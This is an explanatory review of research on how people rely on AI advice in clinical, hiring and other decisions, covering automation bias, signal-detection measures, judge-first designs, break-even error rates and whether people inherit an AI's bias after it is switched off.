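A person and an AI can make the same errors even if the person never sees the AI's advice, because some cases are hard for both. Kokje and colleagues asked 86 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same face, using an AI that was wrong on 7.5% of pairs. When people first decided without help, they were wrong on 10.6% of the pairs the AI got right and 25.6% of the pairs it got wrong. The person and the AI were both wrong on 1.9% of all pairs, more than twice the share expected if their errors were independent.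 When the AI's answer was on screen from the start, people went along with about 28% of its errors, only slightly more than the 25.6% they made without help. Most of the overlap here therefore came from difficult faces rather than from the advice.

The National Academies committee cites studies of flight planning and similar tasks in which people given wrong advice made far more errors than people given none. It describes people as working in series with an AI, because they take its output into account as they judge. To be a reliable check, they would need to work in parallel, judging independently of the AI. If the AI is biased, the errors they share with it will also be concentrated in the cases it is biased about, which is where the organisation most needs someone to disagree.

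### Sensitivity and the evidence threshold

Advice can change how people decide without changing how often they are right. Signal detection theory, which began as a way to study how well people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two parts of a yes-or-no judgement. Sensitivity is how well someone tells real cases from false ones. The criterion is how much evidence they require before saying yes. Both come from the hit rate H, the share of real cases the person accepts, and the false alarm rate F, the share of false cases they accept:

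d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A c of zero is neutral, a positive c means the person demands more evidence, and a negative c means they say yes more readily. Consider a person whose hit and false alarm rates both go up once they have AI advice:

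| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| With advice | 88% | 30% | 1.70 | −0.33 |

AI advice can lead people to call a case real on less evidence without making them better at telling real cases from false ones. Suppose they now catch 88% of real cases instead of 80%, but wrongly flag 30% of the others instead of 20%. If half of 100 cases are real, accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%, and a study that measured only accuracy would report no effect. If 50 of 1,000 cases are real, misses fall from 10 to 6 while false alarms rise from 190 to 285. A cancer screening programme might accept that trade-off, but in a criminal investigation it would put another 95 innocent people under suspicion.

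Lowering the threshold is sometimes correct. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives the standard result that people should need less evidence after a system raises an alert and more when it does not, because the alert changes how likely a real case is. According to *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), people adjust in this direction, but usually too little, a pattern known as "sluggish beta". This fits Collins's view that people often underuse advice.

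The right threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, where a hit is an error they correct and a false alarm is a true statement they change. If there are nine true statements for every wrong one and both mistakes are equally harmful, the checker should change a statement only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely if the statement is wrong as if it is true. If missing an error is nine times as harmful as making a needless change, the checker should change the statement whenever the evidence is more likely if it is wrong than if it is true. On this account, overreliance means requiring more evidence than the stakes justify before correcting the AI.

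### A recommendation or a set of hypotheses?

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures to compare two designs for AI support. A recommendation-driven system gives an answer for the person to accept or reject. A hypothesis-driven system gives no answer but helps the person explore the evidence for and against different possibilities. The 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in each set of 16 words, some of which were included to mislead them. The AI output came from GPT-4 and was 70% accurate. One group had no AI and one had hypothesis-driven support. The other three had a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives.

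Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the threshold (c) did. Compared with people who had no AI, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.21 lower with the exploration tools and 0.34 lower with an explanation. It was 0.09 lower with hypothesis-driven support, but that difference was not statistically significant. People who had a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their threshold between the training phase and the test. Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because measures of accuracy don't detect it.

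Whether the shift did harm is less clear. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (their baseline c was 1.16), and those with recommendations were less reluctant, but still reluctant. If themes were present about half the time, and misses and false alarms mattered equally, the recommendations moved people closer to the best threshold. In work where a false accusation is much worse than a miss, the same shift would be harmful.

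Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, not professionals making decisions in their own field. Greater knowledge predicted better sensitivity but not a different threshold. This is some evidence that expertise gives no protection, but a more direct test would be whether recommendations shifted knowledgeable people less than others.

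The hypothesis-driven design kept people's threshold close to what it was without AI, but it did not make them more accurate, and decisions took 48.5 seconds each, against 28.9 with a plain recommendation. Its advantage in threshold over the plain recommendation was only 0.10, less than twice the standard error of either estimate. Sensitivity improved most in this group between training and test, which suggests that working through the evidence may help people learn. The extra time might be worthwhile for a forensic analyst with a few important cases, but the nurse with a ward full of alarms could not spend it on each one.

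The National Academies committee cites Friesen and colleagues, who found that helicopter pilots tended to follow a single route generated by an advisory system, even when better ones were available. Pilots were more likely to choose the best route when the display showed the constraints and several possible paths. But showing more than one answer is not enough. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers helped people when the AI was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of a question, without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this pattern.

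### Should the person judge first?

A simpler idea is to keep the recommendation but have the person answer before seeing it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness testimony and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. For one of three cases, a fictitious AI system gave the opposite verdict to the one the testimony supported. In that case, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

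The advantage of judging first mostly disappeared once people saw the wrong advice and could revise their answers. After this step, 43.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 34.2% of the AI-first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Few people in either group accepted the AI's verdict. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 accepted it and 32 ended up at "medium". Wrong advice mostly made them unsure, and a case file that recorded only the final rating would not show that many had started with the right answer.

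Professionals can also give AI advice too little weight. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study who diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's output, or 5% of those where they disagreed with it. On findings where experts usually agree, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62% for radiologists who saw its output from the start. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, 94% against 96%. Judging first had anchored them to their own diagnoses. The AI was more accurate than either group, so ignoring it led to avoidable errors. *First Impressions* (2026) similarly reports that shoppers often did not revise their opinion at all when an AI summary came after other customers' reviews.

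Kokje and colleagues tried a more selective version, in which people judged first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. Final accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from showing the answer throughout. People resisted wrong advice well, keeping their correct answer in 84% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them. But when a person and the AI made the same mistake, no message appeared and the person didn't reconsider. Counting those cases, people shared about 38% of the AI's errors, compared with 28% when its answer was always visible. The AI was wrong on only three pairs per person in each condition, but a system that shows its answer only when it differs from the person's cannot expose an error they share.

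Trying a problem before getting AI advice may still help by making people think. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people did better on brain teasers when they had to try each one before getting help from AI. The AI's answers were always helpful, so the experiment does not show whether trying first would help people catch a wrong answer.

With language models, a person who answers first can also influence the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed cases with a customised GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, not a significant difference. Doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering those answers. In a sample of these cases,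 the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not been given them. Newer models may be less easily influenced, but a doctor who wants an independent second opinion can easily avoid the problem by writing down an answer and leaving it out of the chat.

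## How much worse do people decide when the AI is wrong?

Morey and colleagues used the story of the nurse and the dashboard to illustrate an experiment with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

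All participants saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the condition, they saw these alone or with a prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both. Compared with having no AI, participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones.

These percentages are changes in concern, not error rates. Each compares the change with the gap between participants' average concern for emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. Suppose that without AI people rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of four points. If a falsely reassuring prediction lowers their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 3, they are only as concerned as they normally are about a non-emergency patient. That drop equals the whole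 gap, so it counts as 100% worse. At 120% worse, their concern would fall to 2.2.

Participants rated their concern and did not choose treatments, so Ohio State University's description of the result as "an over 100% degradation in proper decision making" does not mean that nobody decided correctly. The figure also comes from the most misleading predictions, so it shows how large the effect can be, not how often it is that large.

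Neither the participants nor the algorithm did better on every case, and some cases that people handled easily without AI were hard for the algorithm. When participants saw a misleading prediction for one of these easy cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to a prediction made no significant difference. Morey and colleagues' follow-up analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. The researchers do not think participants made too little effort or consciously left the decision to the AI.

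The sample was large for this kind of work, since the same laboratory's studies usually have 20 to 30 participants. But it included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show whether years of ward experience would have helped.

### Testing the person and the AI together

The experiment used Joint Activity Testing, which the Ohio State University group has been developing since 2020. The university's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) requires testers, at minimum, to measure people and AI together and to cover the full range of AI performance. Testers choose increasingly difficult cases from the field, including some where the AI does well and some where it fails, and report the results for each kind of case separately.

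Averaging the results can hide a serious problem. Imagine a tool that makes nurses 60% better on nine cases in ten and 110% worse on the tenth. The average is:

0.9 × 60% − 0.1 × 110% = +43%

A hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the tool, without knowing that in one case in ten it makes nurses worse than guessing at identifying which patients are in danger.

Morey and colleagues also warn against just patching each failure found in testing, because no test finds every failure and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather evaluators focus on whether people can notice an unexpected failure and recover from it. They acknowledge that this testing is slow and expensive and needs a lot of expertise. It also cannot show how often a hospital's own patients will resemble the cases on which the AI fails, which the hospital also needs to know before deciding whether the tool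 is worth having.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for all ten practice images, then wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

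| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, but differed when the suggestions were wrong. A test with only correct suggestions would therefore have made the inexperienced radiologists look as good as the experts. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

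Drops of 37 to 60 points are unlikely in an ordinary clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated and had a high error rate. The radiologists also had good reason to trust it, because it was right on all ten practice images. The table compares images where the AI's suggestion was right with images where it was wrong, not reading with and without AI. Radiologists would presumably have misjudged some of the 12 images unaided, but the table does not show how many.

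A team at the University of Nottingham compared how well people read mammograms with and without a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined a set of mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with the tool's marks. The tool had missed 14 of the cancers. The readers caught a median of 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it. This is strong evidence that readers do worse when the tool fails to mark a cancer, because they had found most of these cancers without it.

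False marks did not have the same effect. On 14 cancer-free cases where the tool had marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, compared with 21% without it. The tool scored each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram with marks scored at 10% and 35%, six readers raised a false alarm without AI and two did with it. Alternatively, readers may have wanted stronger evidence of cancer in the second round, which would also explain the extra missed cancers. The researchers recommend that vendors prioritize reducing missed cancers, but without adding marks, since readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

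Experience seems to protect people in some tasks more than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded when an AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel of the brain. In 30 readings of such scans, inexperienced readers called 19 unremarkable without AI but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Thirty readings per group are too few to establish that experts are immune to automation bias, and the experts in Dratsch and colleagues' study clearly were not.

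The least experienced doctors lose the most from a wrong alert but also gain the most from a correct one, according to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, so keeping AI away from junior staff would be a mistake. The gap in accuracy between correct and wrong AI advice also varies with the task. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision aid for autism were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. That 22.5-point drop is serious, but far smaller than the one in mammography.

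### When is a fallible tool better than none?

Even a tool that does great harm when it is wrong can be worth using if it is wrong rarely enough. Consider a person who errs on 20% of cases alone. With AI advice, they err on 10% of cases when the AI is right and 60% when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong on a share e of cases, the team's error rate is:

0.10 × (1 − e) + 0.60 × e = 0.10 + 0.50e

| AI's error rate | Person alone | Person with AI |
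|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 30% |

The team beats the person only while the AI errs on fewer than 20% of cases. In general, the break-even point is:

e* = (error alone − error when AI is right) ÷ (error when AI is wrong − error when AI is right)

Here that is (20 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10), or 20%. An organisation needs all three error rates to calculate it. A vendor's accuracy figure doesn't include any of them, because it covers only how the AI performs without a person.

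It is no coincidence that the break-even point equals the person's own error rate. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, models a clinician who follows the AI on a share R of cases and otherwise relies on their own judgement:

team error = R × (AI's error rate) + (1 − R) × (person's error rate)

With R at 50%, this gives exactly the numbers in the table. The person follows the AI half the time, whether or not it is right. Someone who relies on an AI this indiscriminately will have an error rate between the AI's and their own, so the AI helps them only if it errs less often than they do. Relying on it more increases both the benefit of a better AI and the harm of a worse one, but leaves the break-even point unchanged. With R at 80%, the team would err on 12% of cases when the AI errs on 10%, and on 36% when the AI errs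 on 40%.

People can do better than this if they can tell which answers to reject. If the same person errs on 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong, instead of 60%, the break-even point rises from 20% to 33%. The team also beats the AI whenever the AI errs on more than about 14% of cases, so between 14% and 33% the two together are better than either alone. To improve decisions, transparency has to help people spot the AI's mistakes. Information that makes people trust the AI less in every case only lowers R.

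Tajima uses a simpler version of the model to estimate that an AI must be 89% accurate for a novice nurse with complex cases to err less than 10% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because the data on how much people rely on AI came from online workers predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity based on theory.

### How a helpful tool becomes harmful

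Suppose a hospital buys the tool in the example after it erred on 10% of cases in testing. Staff make 150 errors per 1,000 patients with the tool, compared with 200 without it. The hospital then opens a clinic whose patients differ from those in the training data, and the tool errs on 40% of cases there. Clinic staff make 300 errors per 1,000 patients, 100 more than they would without the tool, even though the software and the staff's habits are the same.

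The hospital's overall record might not show this. If the clinic sees a tenth of all patients, the tool errs on 13% of cases overall and staff using it err on 16.5%, which is still better than the 20% they err on without it. Their average would be better with the tool until the clinic saw a third of the patients. An overall average can hide a steady bias too. The system described earlier, which is right on 95% of cases from a large group and 60% from a smaller one, would lower the staff's error rate to 12.5% for the large group and raise it to 30% for the smaller. If the smaller group made up a tenth of patients, the overall rate would be about 14%, so the hospital could truthfully report an improvement while one patient in ten got worse decisions than before.

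This calculation assumes that people still rely on the tool as much as they did when it worked. They probably adjust somewhat, but perhaps not much. In an experiment by Lu and Yin that Tajima reanalysed, people agreed with a model 66% of the time when it was right on 80% of cases, and 64% of the time when it was right on only half. Some of that agreement is chance, since a person who ignored the model would still often give the same answer, but agreement should have dropped much more with such a bad model. The calculation also assumes that the person does as well at the new clinic as before. If the unfamiliar patients raised the person's own error rate to 40% too, the tool would do no extra harm. An organisation also can't count on people to make up for the AI's errors in unfamiliar conditions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which people and AI together did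 no better than the AI alone on cases unlike its training data.

Researchers in aviation and defence found these problems well before modern machine learning. The National Academies committee cites a 1995 study in which image analysts using an automated target recognition system rarely did better than either the analysts or the system alone. It also cites a 2005 study in which air traffic controllers did better alone than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The committee says wrong advice made people 30–60% more likely to err in the flight-planning and similar studies mentioned earlier.

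An unreliable system can also do harm by making people slow to believe it when it is right. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew simulated drones while looking for targets and watching gauges for faults. Some had no automatic alert, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was 60% reliable and either mostly gave false alarms or mostly missed faults. When the pilots were busy, those with no alert caught 92% of faults, compared with 42% for those whose alert mostly gave false alarms and 58% for those whose alert mostly missed faults.

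Pilots with the false-alarm system took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for those with the perfect system. Pilots whose system missed faults spent more time watching the gauges than pilots with no alert system, but caught fewer faults. The researchers had told the pilots that their system was imperfect and whether it tended towards false alarms or misses, but knowing this did not give them time to check. When they were less busy, every group caught every fault.

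Wickens and colleagues put the threshold below which such automation stops being useful at about 70% reliability. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts it at around 75% and adds that people may keep depending on a system that has fallen below it. These figures are useful warnings, but no single threshold can suit every job, because a pilot who catches 92% of faults unaided needs a much better system than someone who catches half.

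### What the averages show

Experiments on wrong AI advice usually include far more of it than people would get at work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known evidence on the overall effect of working with AI, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

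Both results hold in the worked example. When the AI errs on 10% of cases, the team errs on 15%, which is better than the person alone (20%) but worse than the AI alone. The same experiment could therefore show that AI helps an employer's staff and that the staff don't improve on the AI. Which finding matters depends on whether the law, or common sense, allows the AI to decide alone.

When the AI was better than the person, the team did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, but when the person was better, the team beat both, by 0.46. The second result is more encouraging than Tajima's formula, under which a weaker AI can only make a person's decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

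They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people could have got the same 69% without noticing any of the AI's mistakes, by following it on a random 78% of reviews and trusting themselves on the rest. On the birds, following the AI at random would have produced a result between 73% and 81%, so people must have reached 90% by rejecting its answers mainly when it was wrong. But being better than the AI overall does not guarantee that people will reject its wrong answers. Misleading predictions still led the nursing students astray on cases where they were better than the algorithm.

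The type of task also mattered. When the task was to choose between fixed options, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (effect size −0.27). When it was to create something, such as text or images, they did slightly better (0.19), though the gain itself was not statistically significant. Nearly all the AI systems in the meta-analysis gave advice and left the final decision to a person. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but far too uncertain to show whether this works better.

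The overall loss may not apply to every period. *Confirmation bias* notes that it disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022–23. But it reappears in newer research. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies show the same pattern.

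Laboratory experiments may underestimate how well people could work with AI after practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. In the ten papers that gave this feedback, human–AI teams tended to do slightly better than the person or AI alone (0.12), while teams without it did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback.

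The idea is plausible, but many operators do not get prompt feedback at work either. The Nottingham team relied on three years of follow-up to confirm that a mammogram was normal. A radiologist who has to wait that long to find out whether the AI was right will not learn much about when to trust it.

### Language models and real wards

There is still little evidence on clinicians using language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the research up to June 2025, but only two studies could contribute to its estimate of diagnostic accuracy. The models in such studies are also well behind current ones. A stronger model should be wrong less often and so be more likely to help on average, but we cannot infer from its lower error rate how people will respond to the errors that remain.

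*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a good way to measure that response. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with a GPT-4o-based assistant suggesting diagnoses as they talked. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

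In one trial of an AI diagnostic assistant, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. About 70% of the apparent overreliance might therefore have happened anyway, because doctors often made the same mistakes on the cases the assistant got wrong. The 17-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and at least one author was affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer, so it is unclear from this trial how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

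An AI warning system can help patients on real wards. CONCERN estimates the risk that a patient is deteriorating from nurses' notes and patterns in how closely they are watching the patient. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a year-long study of 60,893 hospital stays on 74 units, about half of them with the system. Patients whose units used it had a 35.6% lower risk of death and spent 11.2% less time in hospital. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that these patients were also roughly 25% more likely to move to intensive care, which is consistent with staff acting on the system's warnings.

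That result is an average over all patients, including any whom the system wrongly rated as safe. A hospital could test whether nurses paid those patients less attention than they otherwise would have by running the system silently on some units, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their assistant. It could then take patients with the same falsely low score and compare those whose nurses saw it with those whose nurses did not.

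## Do people adopt an AI's bias, and does it outlast the AI?

A falsely low AI risk score can mislead a nurse about one patient. If the scores are consistently too low for the same kind of patient, the nurse may start to underestimate those patients' risk too, and could keep doing so after the hospital switches the system off. Experiments show fairly clearly that people take on an AI's bias while its advice is in front of them. There is less evidence that they keep it afterwards, and most of it comes from single online sessions.

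### Choosing between equally good applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were high-status, such as construction manager, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper. Each scenario showed five men's CVs. Two qualified applicants were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers had ChatGPT write the work histories, asked 40 other people to rate them, and used the four closest in quality for each job. Names and memberships of student and cultural associations signalled race. Participants had four minutes to pick three applicants for interview.

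The researchers discarded any scenario in which someone picked the unqualified man, so each person in effect rejected one of four equally good applicants. A choice favoured white applicants if the rejected applicant was not white. The table gives the estimated share of such choices.

| Simulated AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
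| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely biased towards white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Severely biased towards the other group | 9% | 14% |

With no AI or a neutral one, people showed no clear preference. With a moderately biased AI, they favored the same group about as strongly as its recommendations did. That level of bias was realistic because it came from three real language models that had ranked CVs for the same jobs. White applicants made up about three-quarters of the models' top choices. When a severely biased AI recommended only one group, people usually chose that group too.

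For individual applicants, the severe bias made a big difference. When it favoured white men for high-status jobs, people interviewed both white applicants and one of the others in 90.4% of scenarios, and the reverse in 9.6%. The chances of an interview were therefore:

white applicant: 0.904 × 1 + 0.096 × ½ ≈ 95%

other applicant: 0.904 × ½ + 0.096 × 1 ≈ 55%

Without AI, every qualified applicant had a chance of about 75%.

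This design gave participants very little reason to reject the AI's recommendations. If four applicants are equally good, the employer loses nothing by letting the AI break the tie, and no evidence in the CVs suggests that its choice is wrong. Each decision is defensible on its own. The discrimination shows up only across many decisions, and each person saw just one scenario of each kind, so they had almost no chance to notice it. Recruiters who compare applicants of differing quality might follow a biased AI less often, and those who see hundreds of its recommendations might notice the bias or might get used to it. Most participants had little experience of hiring, and nobody's job depended on their choices.

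Doubting the AI protected people only in some cases. In an exploratory analysis, people who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted by about 45 points when a severely biased AI favoured non-white applicants for high-status jobs. People who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when the severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that familiar prejudices are easier to spot, which would mean that people are more likely to miss biases they haven't learned to expect.

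Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. The test, which many employers use in bias training, measures whether people sort words and pictures faster when, for instance, "white" and "high status" share a key than when they do not. People who took it first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The figure pools all the scenarios, including those with no AI. It therefore suggests that the test made choices less stereotyped in general, but does not show that people became better at resisting a biased AI.

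### Instructions and descriptions

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each person read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, then chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

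Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police on Black or Muslim men. Other participants saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had deliberately biased with just 2,000 short example sentences. For some of them, the advice was worded as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Among clinicians given these instructions, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion was not mentioned. The corresponding odds ratios for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72.

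Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If clinicians called the police on 30% of white men (an invented figure), the odds would be 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.54 gives 0.66, so they would call the police on about 40% of Black men in the same situation.

The remaining participants instead saw the description "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model would have recommended medical help. In these groups, the man's race and religion made no significant difference to their decisions, even when the model was biased. Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptions let people use their own judgement.

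That may be right, but the flags reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad. When the model was unbiased, an instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that a non-expert would do so, while a flag had no significant effect. A hospital that switched from instructions to flags might therefore reduce the harm from a biased system but also lose much of the benefit of an accurate one.

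The clinicians' results are more encouraging. A flag from the unbiased model raised their odds of calling the police by 57%, while a flag from the biased model did not raise them. But the biased model also recommended the police more often, and the researchers suggest that clinicians may have found this unreasonable, so the result may not show that they could tell good flags from bad ones. The estimates are also imprecise. For clinicians who saw biased flags, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a man being Black runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes an effect as large as the one that instructions produced.

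In both this study and the hiring experiment, people showed no bias until an AI gave them biased advice. Both also made race obvious, which may have put people on their guard. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have revealed an existing bias. The experiments are therefore better evidence that biased advice changes decisions than that people would decide fairly without it.

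### Who accepts a flawed suggestion?

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between people who catch an AI's errors and people who let them through. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, including the wrong ones. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI.

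Those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who liked AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more of the correct figures but were still more accurate overall.

An employer should be careful about choosing reviewers on this basis, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, a high error rate that favours sceptical reviewers. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong figures and rejects 20% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 10%. With four wrong figures in seven, the sceptic is right 74% of the time and the enthusiast 73%. If only one figure in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right 79% of the time and the enthusiast 87%. Even then, the sceptic would be the better choice if a missed error did much more harm than a needless correction.

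Workers also rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both correct and wrong, when rejecting one meant the extra effort of typing in the right figure. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that people were not just relying on their first impression of it.

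Some errors were hard to see. Workers caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. Someone who does not know the rules will accept a figure that breaks them, no matter how sceptical they are about AI.

### After the AI is switched off

People who only defer to a biased AI should stop making biased decisions once its advice is gone. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using a made-up disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples containing dark and light cells and decided whether each patient was ill. For half the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light. The samples ranged from 80% dark to 20% dark, and everyone had to pass a practice round first.

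A simulated AI labelled each sample as positive or negative. It was right on five samples in six, but always wrong on those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those assisted by the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for those working alone. The difference was a Cohen's d of 0.59, a measure similar to Hedges' g.

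Two further experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a second phase. The table shows how often people misclassified the 40/60 samples.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

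In the second experiment, people made about half as many of these errors once the AI was off, but still over three times as many as people who had never used it. In the third, they hardly improved once it was off. Doing the task alone first, which the third experiment also tested, did not protect people from the AI's bias. They rarely went wrong on the 40 samples they did alone, but their error rate rose fivefold when the AI's advice appeared.

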